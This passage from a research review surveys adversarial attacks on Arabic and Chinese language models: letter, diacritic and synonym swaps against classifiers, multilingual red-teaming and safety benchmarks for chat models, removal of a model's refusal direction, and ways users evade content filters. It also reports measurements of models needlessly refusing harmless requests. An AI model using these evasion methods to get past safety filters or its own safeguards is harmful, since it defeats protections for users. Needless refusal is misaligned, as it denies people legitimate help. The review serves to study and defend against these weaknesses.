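Attacks based on sound and shape depend much more on the language. *SemAttack* used the same search to attack BERT classifiers in English and Chinese, which allows a rough comparison. Typing errors succeeded on 42% of English reviews and 21% of English entailment pairs, while Chinese characters that looked or sounded similar succeeded on 97% of news titles and 86% of finance texts. WordNet synonyms were more successful in English than in Chinese, at 85% and 54% compared with 16% and 33% on the same tasks. The exact gaps mean little because the tasks differ between languages and WordNet may offer fewer Chinese synonyms. Still, the results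 agree with the human ratings in *Expanding Scope*, where homophones preserved the meaning better than synonyms did.

Of the methods in these experiments, replacing important words with homophones also comes closest to being model-universal. In the 2025 tests, it weakened all nine models without any search against the victim model. However, it is not one fixed change, since each sentence needs its own replacement characters. It is also far from language-universal, because English has relatively few exact homophones and would offer far fewer replacements.

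## Controlled experiments in Arabic

The Arabic experiments, like the Chinese ones, alter each text separately, so they test types of change rather than one fixed trigger. Arabic spelling and grammar allow changes that English and Chinese do not, such as adding vowel marks that writers normally leave out. Researchers have reported some very large effects since 2019, but several look smaller when readers check how accuracy was measured and whether the altered texts kept their meaning.

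### What the script and grammar offer an attacker

The 28 letters of Arabic mostly stand for consonants and long vowels. Diacritics above or below the letters show short vowels, but writers usually omit them and readers work out the vowels from context. The letters من, for example, can be *man* ("who") or *min* ("from"). Adding the correct diacritics gives a fluent reader no new information, but it adds characters to the model's input.

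Many Arabic letters differ only in their dots. In the middle of a word, ت and ي differ only in whether their two dots are above or below the letter. Unlike diacritics, dots are required. Changing them turns يكتب ("he writes") into تكتب ("she writes") or نكتب ("we write").

Most Arabic words combine a root, usually of three consonants, with a pattern of vowels and extra letters. The root k-t-b gives كتاب ("book"), كاتب ("writer") and مكتب ("office"). Short words such as "and", "the" and "our" attach to their neighbours. In a sample sentence from PyPI's *AraBERTv2 / AraGPT2 / AraELECTRA*, the documentation for a family of Arabic models, the software splits زمننا ("our time") into زمن ("time") and نا ("our"). Each stem therefore appears in many written forms, and a program that swaps words has to keep the attached pieces intact.

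In Arabic, an adjective must agree with its noun in gender, number and definiteness, which gives an attacker several small ways to break a sentence's grammar. Arabic speakers also write in both Modern Standard Arabic, the shared language of news and books, and regional dialects, which have no fixed spelling.

| Kind of change | Original | Altered | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diacritics | من ("who" or "from") | مَنْ ("who") | Marks settle the pronunciation |
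| Lookalike letter | ممتع ("enjoyable") | مميع | Two dots move from above the line to below it |
| Sound-alike letter | قضية ("issue") | قدية | A plain *d* replaces a heavier one |
| Agreement | فندق مريح ("a comfortable hotel") | فندق مريحة | The adjective becomes feminine, but the noun is masculine |
| Synonym | الصديق ("the friend") | الرفيق ("the companion") | A near-synonym replaces the word |
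| Dialect spelling | هو ("he") | هوا | An added letter follows the spoken form |

### Agreement errors and lookalike letters

In their 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples in Arabic*, Alshemali and Kalita attacked Arabic classifiers by breaking the agreement between nouns and adjectives. According to Alshahrani's (2022) notes on the paper, which have the same title, the two researchers used a grammar program to identify adjectives and chose the one that had the most influence on the classifier. They then switched it between definite and indefinite, masculine and feminine, or singular, dual and plural.

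Accuracy fell from 100% to 47.0% for a two-way LSTM on hotel reviews, and to 49.6% for a convolutional network on book reviews. Because accuracy started at 100%, they probably tested only texts the models had classified correctly, in which case the attack succeeded about half the time. They also tested two classifiers that are not neural networks. A support vector machine lost 33 points, while XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, lost nearly 50, almost as many as the networks.

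Ten native speakers labelled 200 of the altered texts. Their labels can show whether the sentiment stayed the same, but not whether the errors were hard to see, and most fluent readers would notice a feminine adjective after a masculine noun. Some of the changes leave the Arabic grammatically correct. For example, removing the second "the" from الفندق المريح ("the comfortable hotel") gives the sentence الفندق مريح ("the hotel is comfortable").

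Two years later, in *Character-level Adversarial Examples in Arabic*, Alshemali and Kalita imitated the spelling mistakes of people learning Arabic. They sorted easily confused letters into 13 groups, one of which contains ج, ح and خ. Their program finds the most important word in a text, tries every swap within these groups and keeps the one that most reduces the classifier's confidence. In a favourable book review, changing ممتع ("enjoyable") to مميع lowered the predicted rating from 3 to 1 on a four-point scale.

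They tested 1,280 texts per task:

| Model | Task | Accuracy before (%) | One letter in one word (%) | Two letters in one word (%) | One letter in each of five words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way LSTM | Book reviews | 80.0 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 48.4 |
| Convolutional network | Book reviews | 82.0 | 61.1 | 56.4 | 56.8 |
| BERT | News topics | 90.0 | 67.5 | 65.0 | Not tested |
| XLNet | News topics | 92.1 | 75.0 | 72.5 | Not tested |

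The first changed letter caused most of the drop in accuracy. Altering four more words lowered accuracy by only another 4 to 6 points. The two review models use a fixed list of words and treat any misspelling as "unknown", so changing one letter is enough to make a word unrecognizable to them. The news result is more surprising, because the articles average 275 words and most must contain many clues to the topic.

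Alshemali and Kalita used two Arabic word collections to reject swaps that produced another real word. This sensible safeguard failed on their own example, مميع, which is a real word for something that thins or dilutes and appears in the Arabic term for blood thinners. They did not test whether people could read the altered texts, relying instead on research in which jumbled letters slowed readers by about 11%. That research is not directly comparable, because moving dots changes which letters a word contains, and jumbling only changes their order.

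### Synonyms

*Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2024) adapted the TextFooler procedure to Arabic. It kept TextFooler's word ranking but took replacements from AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, which predicted 50 candidates for each hidden word. A grammar tagger and a multilingual sentence encoder then filtered the results, with a minimum similarity of 0.80. This is a fuller set of tools than Lent could use for Arabic in the 70-language experiment.

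They attacked three classifiers on 1,000 hotel reviews, mostly in standard Arabic, and 1,000 social media posts, mostly in dialect. The best-known result is that AraBERT lost 26.9 points of accuracy on the dialect posts, while the two older networks lost 5.8 each. But what the paper calls accuracy under attack is the average of the models' prediction scores, which is closer to a measure of confidence:

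| Model | Texts | Ordinary test accuracy (%) | Average score before (%) | Average score after (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Hotel reviews | 75 | 32.09 | 32.05 | 50 |
| LSTM | Hotel reviews | 80 | 34.82 | 33.90 | 51 |
| AraBERT | Hotel reviews | 83 | 88.59 | 73.90 | 51 |
| Convolutional network | Dialect posts | 77 | 45.15 | 39.31 | 30 |
| LSTM | Dialect posts | 83 | 47.48 | 41.73 | 25 |
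| AraBERT | Dialect posts | 86 | 90.55 | 63.62 | 26 |

On hotel reviews, the attack flipped half of the convolutional network's answers while lowering its average score by 0.04 points, so the score is not a substitute for accuracy. The attack's success rate was about the same on all three models, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that BERT models are more susceptible. The attack worked less often on dialect posts than on hotel reviews. Alshahrani and colleagues attribute this to the looser rules of the dialects, but the tasks also differ in text length and number of labels.

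Four native speakers, two of them with degrees in Arabic, rated 150 altered hotel reviews, but nobody rated the dialect posts. The altered reviews scored 94.5% to 98% as high as the originals for grammar. Their average ratings for similarity of meaning were 86.5% to 88.5% of the maximum, or about 4.4 on a five-point scale. These are good scores, much better than those for Chinese synonym attacks in *Expanding Scope*.

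In the printed examples, though, the attack seems to change the correct label as well as the wording. In one hotel review, it changed "good" to "excellent", and the classifier correctly changed its label from "good" to "excellent". In a dialect post, "May God have mercy on Nadine", which people say of the dead, became "May God protect Nadine", which they say of the living. The classifier's label changed from negative to positive, and a reader would probably agree with the new label. An altered text can be rated as very similar to the original even when the original label no longer fits, because changing a single word may be enough to change the correct label.

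The paper also reports that altered texts transferred between models and that AraBERT was the most affected. Each transfer score is a model's accuracy on the original texts minus its accuracy on the altered ones. In all 12 comparisons, however, the two accuracies add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Independent accuracies would not do this, since a model can classify both versions of a text correctly. The transfer scores are therefore hard to interpret.

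#### A suspiciously good defence

Radman and Duwairi (2024), in *Towards a robust deep learning framework for Arabic sentiment analysis*, used white-box access. Their attack moves each word's embedding in the direction that increases the model's loss, then picks the closest match among that word's ten nearest neighbours. They trained seven models on book reviews. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 57.6% for an LSTM, and from 81.9% to 47.5% for a model combining an LSTM with a convolutional layer. The most robust model, built on attention layers, fell from 77.7% to 66.2%.

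They then trained the models on attacked reviews, and in two of three versions also perturbed the models' weights during training. Trained on both ordinary and attacked reviews, the LSTM reached an F1 score of 81.6 on ordinary reviews and 84.7 on attacked ones. Trained on attacked reviews alone, it reached 73.2 and 88.6.

Attacked reviews should not be easier for a model to classify than ordinary ones. One possible explanation is that the attack uses the correct label to choose each replacement, so the new words can hint at that label, and the model learns to use these hints during training. If so, the recovery would not extend to an attack that chose its words differently. Adversarial training helped AraBERT much less in the work of Alshahrani and colleagues, raising its average score under attack by only 2 to 3 points.

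### Letters that sound alike, spam and offensive language

Sound-based changes were the most damaging kind in the 2025 Chinese tests, but the one Arabic experiment devoted to them found a much weaker effect. In *Adversarial examples in Arabic language*, Laatyaoui and Saber (2026) swapped letters such as س and ص, two kinds of *s*, or, if a word contained none of the target letters, added a letter to its end. On book reviews, changing one word lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 74.1% to 71.8%, and changing five words lowered it to 69.2%, which are success rates of only about 3% and 7%.

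Swapping lookalike letters in the same experiment lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, compared with more than 20 in 2021. The choice of model may explain the difference. Laatyaoui and Saber started from the standard English version of BERT, whose vocabulary contains very few Arabic words, so it splits most Arabic text into tiny pieces. A changed letter then affects one piece rather than a whole word. Their results are weak evidence about models built for Arabic, although 219 of the 696 texts that misled this classifier also misled one based on AraBERT.

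Their test of whether people notice the changes is more useful. Twenty native speakers saw each altered review for 15 seconds. They spotted 44% of the sound-based changes and 52% of the lookalike ones, a difference of only four reviews out of 50. They missed 69% of the extra letters at the end of a word and 33% of the swapped letters.

Other researchers have studied filtering tasks rather than reviews. Laatyaoui and Saber describe a 2024 study of offensive language in which replacing words that an explanation method had identified as important misled two Arabic models, AraBERT and QARiB. The thesis *Adversary-Aware, Machine Learning-based Detection of Spam in Twitter Hashtags* aims to develop detectors that withstand adversarial examples and adapt to new attacks, using health-related spam in Arabic hashtags as a case study. Alajmi and two co-authors developed six attacks against Arabic spam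 classifiers, then reused them in the largest comparison of Arabic models among these studies.

### Five models and six attacks

Alajmi and colleagues released that comparison in July 2026. It tests sentiment classification of tweets in standard and dialectal Arabic. They trained five models on about 14,700 tweets and set aside about 1,080 for testing. AraBERT had been pretrained mainly on standard Arabic, MARBERT on both standard Arabic and dialects, and CAMeLBERT on classical, standard and dialectal text. The other two were multilingual BERT and XLM-T, a multilingual model trained on tweets.

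Three of the attacks change characters, by adding diacritics, swapping lookalike letters or respelling words to suggest another dialect. Two others replace words, with synonyms from AraBERT or with different conjunctions, starting with the words that contribute most to the prediction. The last attack rewrites the whole tweet.

The numbers before and after each arrow in the table show accuracy under attack before and after adversarial training. All figures are rounded percentages.

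| Attack | AraBERT | MARBERT | CAMeLBERT | Multilingual BERT | XLM-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 99 | 95 | 87 | 94 |
| Diacritics | 2 → 23 | 94 → 96 | 15 → 30 | 45 → 56 | 65 → 73 |
| Lookalike letters | 0 → 21 | 86 → 90 | 17 → 34 | 48 → 57 | 73 → 79 |
| Dialect spelling | 91 → 93 | 97 → 99 | 64 → 78 | 65 → 80 | 80 → 88 |
| Synonyms | 81 → 87 | 60 → 84 | 71 → 86 | 48 → 71 | 50 → 78 |
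| Conjunctions | 36 → 49 | 98 → 99 | 74 → 81 | 83 → 86 | 55 → 76 |
| Paraphrase | 14 → 52 | 14 → 62 | 22 → 67 | 28 → 61 | 11 → 48 |

The models have very different weaknesses. Diacritics lowered AraBERT's score by 92 points and MARBERT's by only 5. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT handles unusual characters better because it was trained on a huge, messy collection of tweets, some in mixed scripts. AraBERT resisted synonyms best, perhaps because it had also generated the replacements, so they were words it already rated as likely. CAMeLBERT did worst on dialect spelling even though its training data included dialects.

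Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 76 points on average and was the only attack that seriously damaged all five models. Each of the other five attacks left at least one model within 13 points of its original accuracy, so none of them comes close to being universal across models, even among closely related classifiers on one set of tweets.

Adversarial training helped least against changes to letters and marks. It recovered about 23% of the accuracy lost to diacritics and to lookalike letters, averaged over the models, compared with 53% for paraphrases and 61% for synonyms. Dialect spelling, also a character attack, was an exception. Training recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to it, though the attack had done little damage to begin with. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary tweets by 1 to 2 points and increased training time by 25% to 40%.

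### Do the altered tweets keep their meaning?

Alajmi and colleagues state that their altered tweets are grammatical and close in meaning to the originals, but they did not ask people to judge them. Whether added diacritics preserve the meaning depends largely on which marks the program adds. مَنْ is a correct spelling of "who", but مِنْ in its place would mean "from". The paper describes inserting a variety of marks and does not require them to be correct. Readers could probably ignore wrong marks and still recognise a tweet's sentiment, but only a human test could confirm this. Swapping dots is riskier because the paper, unlike Alshemali and Kalita, describes no check for real words.

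The paper does report two automatic similarity scores. For paraphrases, they average 39% and 61%. The higher one may sound acceptable, but it comes from the formula

similarity = 1 − θ/π

where θ is the angle between the vectors that represent the two sentences. Perpendicular vectors, which indicate unrelated sentences, score 50% on this scale, and a score of 61% corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.35. Alshahrani and colleagues rejected anything below 0.80. The two scores also contradict each other. Changing conjunctions, which affects a few short words, gave more than 90% on one and about 50% on the other, so at least one of them is a poor guide to meaning.

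A more basic problem with paraphrasing is that the rewritten tweets came from a summarising model, and summaries leave things out. In the paper's example, a sentence meaning "A friend is the one who comforts you in hard times" becomes "The friend in hard times". If the missing words express the sentiment, the original label no longer applies.

The low accuracies also make the 76-point drop weak evidence that these models fail on ordinary rewording. The task has only two labels, so a classifier that could not understand the tweets would still be right about half the time, unless one label were much more common in the test set. The character and word attacks can push accuracy far below half because they tailor their changes to each model. The paraphrases were identical for all five models, yet accuracy fell to between 11% and 28%. All five models gave most of the rewritten tweets the opposite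 label, possibly because the rewriting changed the tweets' sentiment. The researchers may also have kept only the paraphrases that worked, although the paper does not mention this.

### Removing the diacritics

The most dramatic result that looks valid, AraBERT's fall from 94% to 2%, has a simple remedy. AraBERT's developers recommend cleaning all text with their software before training or testing. According to the PyPI documentation, this removes eight kinds of diacritic by default. It also removes the optional stroke that stretches a word, which an attacker could insert too. The code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has the same default for every version it lists.

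The tweets contained no diacritics before the attack. If the attack adds only marks that the software removes, cleaning restores each tweet exactly, and every model returns to its original accuracy. Normalisation gives the same guarantee against encoding attacks. AraBERT would return to 94% without retraining, compared with 23% after adversarial training. Alajmi and colleagues do not report this test. Their diacritics must have reached the models uncleaned, because otherwise the attack would have had no effect.

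The default setting probably also explains why AraBERT did so badly. According to a note in the code, the software applies the same cleaning that AraBERT's training text went through. A model that has hardly ever seen diacritics is likely to break a marked word into unfamiliar pieces. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a developer makes the realistic mistake of skipping a recommended step, but it doesn't show that AraBERT has a weakness on correctly prepared text.

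Removing diacritics discards information, such as the difference between "who" and "from". The loss is small in practice because most Arabic text has no diacritics, so models already have to rely on context. Radman and Duwairi removed diacritics because their word embeddings had no entries for them.

No such remedy exists for lookalike letters, which reduced AraBERT's score to 0%. Radman and Duwairi's cleaning also merges some letter variants, including ة and ه, but that would undo swaps in only one of Alshemali and Kalita's 13 groups. A program could remove all the dots, but then بيت ("house"), بنت ("girl") and نبت ("it sprouted") would become the same word. Converting Chinese characters to pinyin had the same drawback. A spelling corrector that uses context could repair many swaps, though it would struggle with those that produce another plausible word.

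### Competing claims to be first

Alajmi and colleagues describe their work as the first of its kind to evaluate the adversarial robustness of Arabic models, but their own literature review includes Arabic attacks from 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2024. All six kinds of attack they use come from the earlier spam study. The paper is mainly useful for comparing how three Arabic and two multilingual models perform under the same attacks.

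Other papers on Arabic also claim to be first. Alshahrani and colleagues call theirs the first word-level study in Arabic, but Alshalan and Rekabdar had already replaced words in 2023, lowering AraBERT's accuracy by 7 points with random choices and by 37 with gradients. In 2024, Radman and Duwairi also aimed to be first. Laatyaoui and Saber claim the first character-level attack on a pre-trained model for Arabic sentiment, but their own table lists one on AraBERT from 2024. These repeated claims suggest that researchers working on Arabic often miss each other's papers, which helps explain why they keep testing the same small attacks on different datasets with no shared benchmark.

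The experiments also use only older classifiers, BERT-type models or earlier, and nearly all the detailed results concern sentiment. Alajmi and colleagues leave GPT-type models, and tasks such as question answering and dialect identification, to future work. Large models trained on far more Arabic, including text with diacritics and spelling mistakes, may be affected quite differently by a misplaced dot.

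## Tests of chat models and deployed text filters in both languages

Unlike classifiers, chat models may answer a harmful request instead of refusing it. Many studies measure this in Arabic or Chinese, but most mainly count such answers and do not search for ways to make a model fail.

### Safety tests and adversarial tests

A multilingual *safety test* puts the same harmful requests to a model in several languages and counts how many it answers. An *adversarial test* searches for wording that makes the model answer requests it would normally refuse.

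Safety tests provide the baseline for adversarial tests. Suppose a model answers 2 of 100 harmful requests in English and 12 of 100 in Chinese, and a trigger raises both figures to 40. The trigger adds 38 answers in English but only 28 in Chinese. Meade and colleagues allowed for such differences in baseline by counting only the additional harmful answers that a trigger produced.

A low failure rate on simpler tests is weak evidence that a model can resist an attack. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that ChatGPT failed on 1.6% and 3.1% of the prompts in two simpler Chinese tests, but on 53% of those in FLAMES, whose adversarial prompts draw on local values. Part of the gap may come from stricter grading, since FLAMES also covers Chinese values such as harmony and benevolence.

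### The same requests in several languages

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) introduced XSafety, an early multilingual benchmark, in *All Languages Matter*. It has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, divided into 14 categories. Six of the categories are adversarial attacks, such as telling the model to play a role. In 2025 a different group, Wang and colleagues, gave the three models in which they had compared refusal directions 572 harmful requests, machine-translated from English.

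The table shows the share of unsafe replies in XSafety and the share of harmful requests answered in the 2025 test:

| Test | Model | English (%) | Arabic (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety | ChatGPT | 1.0 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| XSafety | PaLM 2 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 21.6 |
| XSafety | Llama 2 | 14.6 | Not tested | 26.5 |
| XSafety | Vicuna | 6.0 | 56.6 | 10.6 |
| 572 requests | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 6.1 | 11.9 |
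| 572 requests | Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| 572 requests | Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

Every model did best in English, but whether Arabic or Chinese was weaker depended on the model. XSafety's overall average is higher for Arabic (27.7%) than for Chinese (16.7%) only because of Vicuna. On ChatGPT and PaLM 2, Arabic averaged 13.3% and Chinese 14.9%. In the 2025 test, Llama 3.1 answered about 33 more requests in Chinese than in Arabic. Qwen2.5 answered about eight more in Arabic and Gemma 2 about four more, but gaps that small could easily be due to chance.

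The amount of text available in a language does not explain the pattern well. Japanese and Korean both have plenty, yet Llama 3.1 answered 25.0% of the requests in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean. Poor translation out of English cannot fully explain the English advantage either, because 13 of XSafety's 14 categories came from a Chinese source, so the English prompts in those categories are also translations.

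The baseline rates in the 2025 study are a poor guide to what an attacker with access to a model's internals can achieve. Gemma 2 had the lowest rates in the table, but when the researchers suppressed its refusal direction, it answered about 90% or more of the requests in nearly every language.

#### Government joint tests

An international network of government AI safety institutes has run joint tests of AI models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three published exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and reports finding no later ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual part of the February 2025 exercise. That part tested two open models, Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese but not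 Arabic.

On average, human annotators judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The rates for most languages were slightly lower than for English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English rate. Protection was weakest against the 251 of 699 prompts that tried to override a model's instructions, particularly in languages other than English.

Those 251 prompts test translated attacks, since the researchers translated them from an English collection. They seem to have worked somewhat better after translation. However, the published rates cover the whole category and don't show whether the same prompts succeeded in each language, so readers can't use them to identify an attack that works in all the tested languages.

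### Tests made for Arabic

*Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is the most clearly adversarial of the Arabic chat-model tests. Human testers tried eight strategies against seven models, and the prompts that worked best formed a benchmark of 801 prompts in standard Arabic. Trained annotators rated 68% of replies from Claude 3.7 Sonnet as safe, compared with 58% for ALLaM, a Saudi model, and 54% for GPT-4o.

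The testers kept the prompts that caused the most harmful replies, so these rates do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. Asking outright was among the most effective strategies, so many of the failures required no attack. The benchmark also has no English version, so it is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that safety training does not readily transfer between languages. About a quarter of the prompts concern respect for Islamic and Arab culture, so some "unsafe" replies may be offensive or inaccurate rather than dangerous.

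*SalamahBench*, by Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), is much larger, with 8,270 harmful prompts, each in standard Arabic and in the Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan dialects. The prompts come mostly from nine existing collections, including XSafety. The paper calls the share of unsafe replies the "attack success rate", although many of the prompts are plain requests.

The effect of dialect depended on the model. Averaged over 11 kinds of harm, the share of unsafe responses from Karnak, an Arabic model, rose from 21.5% in standard Arabic to 25.4% in the dialects. The share for Fanar, a model from Qatar, rose from 11.4% to 12.9%. ALLaM's fell from 7.4% to 6.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from no change.

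However, a language model wrote the dialect versions by translating the standard Arabic ones, and the researchers describe native speakers checking only 120 translations, all into Egyptian Arabic. AraSafe, one of the source collections, is closer to real usage. According to Mustafa and Wu, 110 native speakers from eight countries wrote its roughly 12,000 prompts, though about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. AraSafe does not record which dialect each prompt is in, so *SalamahBench* first had to convert them to standard Arabic.

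General safety tests can also miss problems that matter to Arabic speakers. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) collected 29,214 ratings from native speakers of replies to 1,623 open-ended Arabic prompts. Models scored above 89 on general safety benchmarks, but 2.71 to 3.84 out of 5 for cultural appropriateness. The best general model and the best Arabic model scored almost the same, but raters often marked down the general model for a secular framing and the Arabic model for inventing sayings of the Prophet or misquoting the Quran. Invented sayings are factual errors, while the objection to a secular framing depends on the reader's values.

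### How translation distorts results

Translation software may refuse to translate harmful text. One Arabic test set lost some of its prompts this way, and Abdelnasser and colleagues point out that the remaining prompts were probably milder. Their own translator at first refused 157 of 41,350 dialect translations. They retried these, using a second model where necessary, and only two remained unresolved. Without this step, the losses would have been few but mainly among the most harmful requests.

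A translator can also change a prompt without refusing it. Mustafa and Wu describe a Chinese and English benchmark whose makers stopped using ChatGPT as a translator because it sometimes altered unsafe answers. The makers eventually dropped the category of sensitive topics because the correct answers to political questions differed too much between the two languages.

Even an accurate translation may change what a prompt tests. One prompt in the joint government exercise concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotators of the Cantonese replies applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful.

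These errors bias results in different directions. Losing the most harmful prompts makes a model look safer, while a garbled request may hide the harmful purpose or leave the model unable to give a useful answer. A gap of a few points between English and Arabic could therefore come from translation alone.

### How automatic judges distort results

Reading tens of thousands of replies is expensive, so researchers often have another model decide which ones are unsafe. *SalamahBench* shows how much the choice of judge matters. The table gives the share of replies that each judge marked unsafe, over standard Arabic and all five dialects:

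| Judge | Fanar 2 (%) | Karnak 1 (%) | ALLaM 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, counting "controversial" replies as unsafe | 9.2 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, counting only "unsafe" replies | 4.2 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2.7 | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| PolyGuard | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard rate Karnak the least safe of the three models, while PolyGuard rates it the safest. PolyGuard's rating is the least credible, because it flagged only 6.7% of the replies that human annotators had marked unsafe.

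GPT-4o did little better as a judge of the replies that Abed and colleagues collected. It found about 22% of the unsafe ones, and its overall accuracy was about 50%. If 50 of 100 replies were unsafe, and both figures refer to a simple choice between safe and unsafe, the judge would correctly flag 11 unsafe replies, miss 39 and wrongly flag 11 safe ones. It would therefore label 22 replies unsafe when 50 were.

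Other judges have made the opposite mistake, marking safe replies as unsafe. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, re-examined a benchmark whose creators had found models much more vulnerable in Arabic than in English. People checked a random sample of replies and found that many the automatic judge had counted as unsafe were acceptable, and the team changed one of the judge's questions. Developers of Arabic models have an interest in that conclusion, but it fits evidence from the XSafety benchmark. Of 100 replies on which two possible judges for XSafety disagreed, GPT-4 had wrongly marked 70 as unsafe.

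In the joint government exercise, the model judge and the human annotators disagreed on 10.6% of Mandarin replies. The most common reason for disagreement across languages was that the judge often accepted replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the third exercise, which used two model judges in English and eight other languages. A second judge helps identify doubtful cases, but both judges may make the same mistake.

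### Harmless requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, therefore used harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, in English and five other languages, including Arabic and Chinese. They compared each model with a copy whose refusal direction they had removed, and had GPT-5-mini choose the more helpful reply. The "safety cost" for a language L is

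Cost(L) = P(the judge prefers the copy's reply | L).

If the judge prefers the copy's reply on 60 of 100 Arabic requests and 45 of 100 English ones, Arabic speakers face an extra disadvantage of 15 percentage points. Outright refusals explain only part of the disadvantage. Often both models answered the question, but the original model's reply was less informative.

In Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, the cost was generally higher outside English, though the gap was smaller in Llama. In Qwen3, the cost was highest in English, at 57.4%, compared with 55.6% in Chinese and 44.1% in Arabic, so the paper's summary that other languages "consistently" cost more is too strong. Yoon and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 result to safeguards that often fail to respond outside English, which also leaves users less protected.

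A native speaker of Chinese checked about 100 of the judge's choices and mostly agreed with them. No Arabic speaker did the same, so the Arabic figures are less certain.

In one benchmark that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic than in English but refused harmless requests more often. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks in their review systematically measure such needless refusals.

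### Filters for local languages

Many services also run a separate filter that checks messages before or after the chat model sees them. A filter may work well in one language and hardly at all in another. In a Singaporean benchmark that Mustafa and Wu describe, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails had an F1 score of 66.50% on Singlish, the local variety of English, and 0.06% on Chinese. With a score that low, the filter must have missed nearly all the harmful Chinese text, even without an attack designed to evade it.

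Local knowledge can matter as much as the language. For *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin on subjects such as scams, medical rumours and political manipulation. Half are harmless but closely resemble the harmful ones. One prompt spreads a Taiwanese rumour that shrimp and lemon juice together produce arsenic, and its harmless partner debunks it, so a filter that only looked for the words "shrimp" and "lemon" would get one of them wrong.

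Breeze Guard, the filter built by Hsu and colleagues, beat Granite Guardian 3.3, a general filter of the same size, by 0.17 in overall F1 and by 0.66 on scams. It did slightly worse on English tests. Hsu and colleagues argue that a filter needs a base model that already knows the local culture, because safety training alone cannot supply this knowledge. The comparison does not establish this, because Breeze Guard was also trained on examples aimed at the same six kinds of harm as the benchmark. The benchmark has 200 harmful prompts across the six categories, so the result for each category rests on only a few dozen examples.

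*FanarGuard* (2025) describes a similar filter for Arabic that rates text on culture as well as harm. The filter gives its highest cultural rating to text that strongly respects religious and social expectations. Both projects test filters on ordinary text, so they don't show how well the filters would handle deliberate changes to spelling.

### Undotted Arabic on social media

In *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models*, Rom and Bar (2021) noticed that some social media users were using special keyboards and apps to remove the dots from Arabic letters and avoid automatic filters. Some words become identical without their dots, but Rom and Bar think most native speakers can still follow the text from context.

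Their study shows that the practice existed, but not how common it was, because it did not count undotted posts. It also did not test any platform's filter. Users may have believed the trick worked because their posts stayed up, but a filter might not have removed the same posts with dots.

Rom and Bar did test the effect in the laboratory. They trained CAMeLBERT, one of the Arabic models that Alajmi and colleagues later attacked, on normal text and then gave it undotted text. The first task was sentiment classification and the second was finding names of people, places and organisations. The table gives F1 scores in percent:

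| Text and treatment | Sentiment | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 70.55 | 81.39 |
| Undotted text | 44.86 | 9.16 |
| Undotted text, dots also removed from the model's vocabulary | 64.50 | 72.85 |
| Undotted text, undotted spellings added to the vocabulary | 65.03 | 71.68 |
| Undotted text, dots restored by another model | 68.27 | 67.97 |

The scores fell so far because many undotted letters are not in the modern Arabic alphabet, and the tokeniser treated words containing them as unknown. The lookalike attacks on Arabic classifiers instead swap one ordinary letter for another.

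All three repairs worked without retraining CAMeLBERT. Removing the dots from its vocabulary is a form of normalisation, and the results show roughly how much harm that does. About a fifth of the 30,000 tokens became identical to others, and scores stayed 6 to 9 points below those for normal text. Adding undotted spellings alongside the normal ones does less harm, because dotted text keeps its original tokens.

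In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) asked Arab annotators to judge 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, with ten annotators per post. They found a clear gap between how the annotators understood Facebook's rules and how Facebook applied them. Some users who disguise their posts to evade a filter may therefore believe that they are protecting permitted speech. The sample contains only deleted posts, so it doesn't measure how often Facebook missed posts that broke its rules.

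### Homophones on Weibo

Chinese internet users have long disguised sensitive words with homophones. A well-known example is 河蟹 ("river crab"), which sounds almost the same as 和谐 ("harmonise"), a slang term for censorship. In a 2015 experiment, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert tested homophones on Sina Weibo, a large Chinese social network (*Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*). They took 608 posts that Weibo had previously censored and reposted each one both unchanged and with homophones in place of the words they believed had triggered the censorship. They then monitored the posts for 48 hours.

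| Outcome | Unchanged posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Published | 552 | 576 |
| Removed while the account stayed active | 31 | 177 |
| Lost along with the account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

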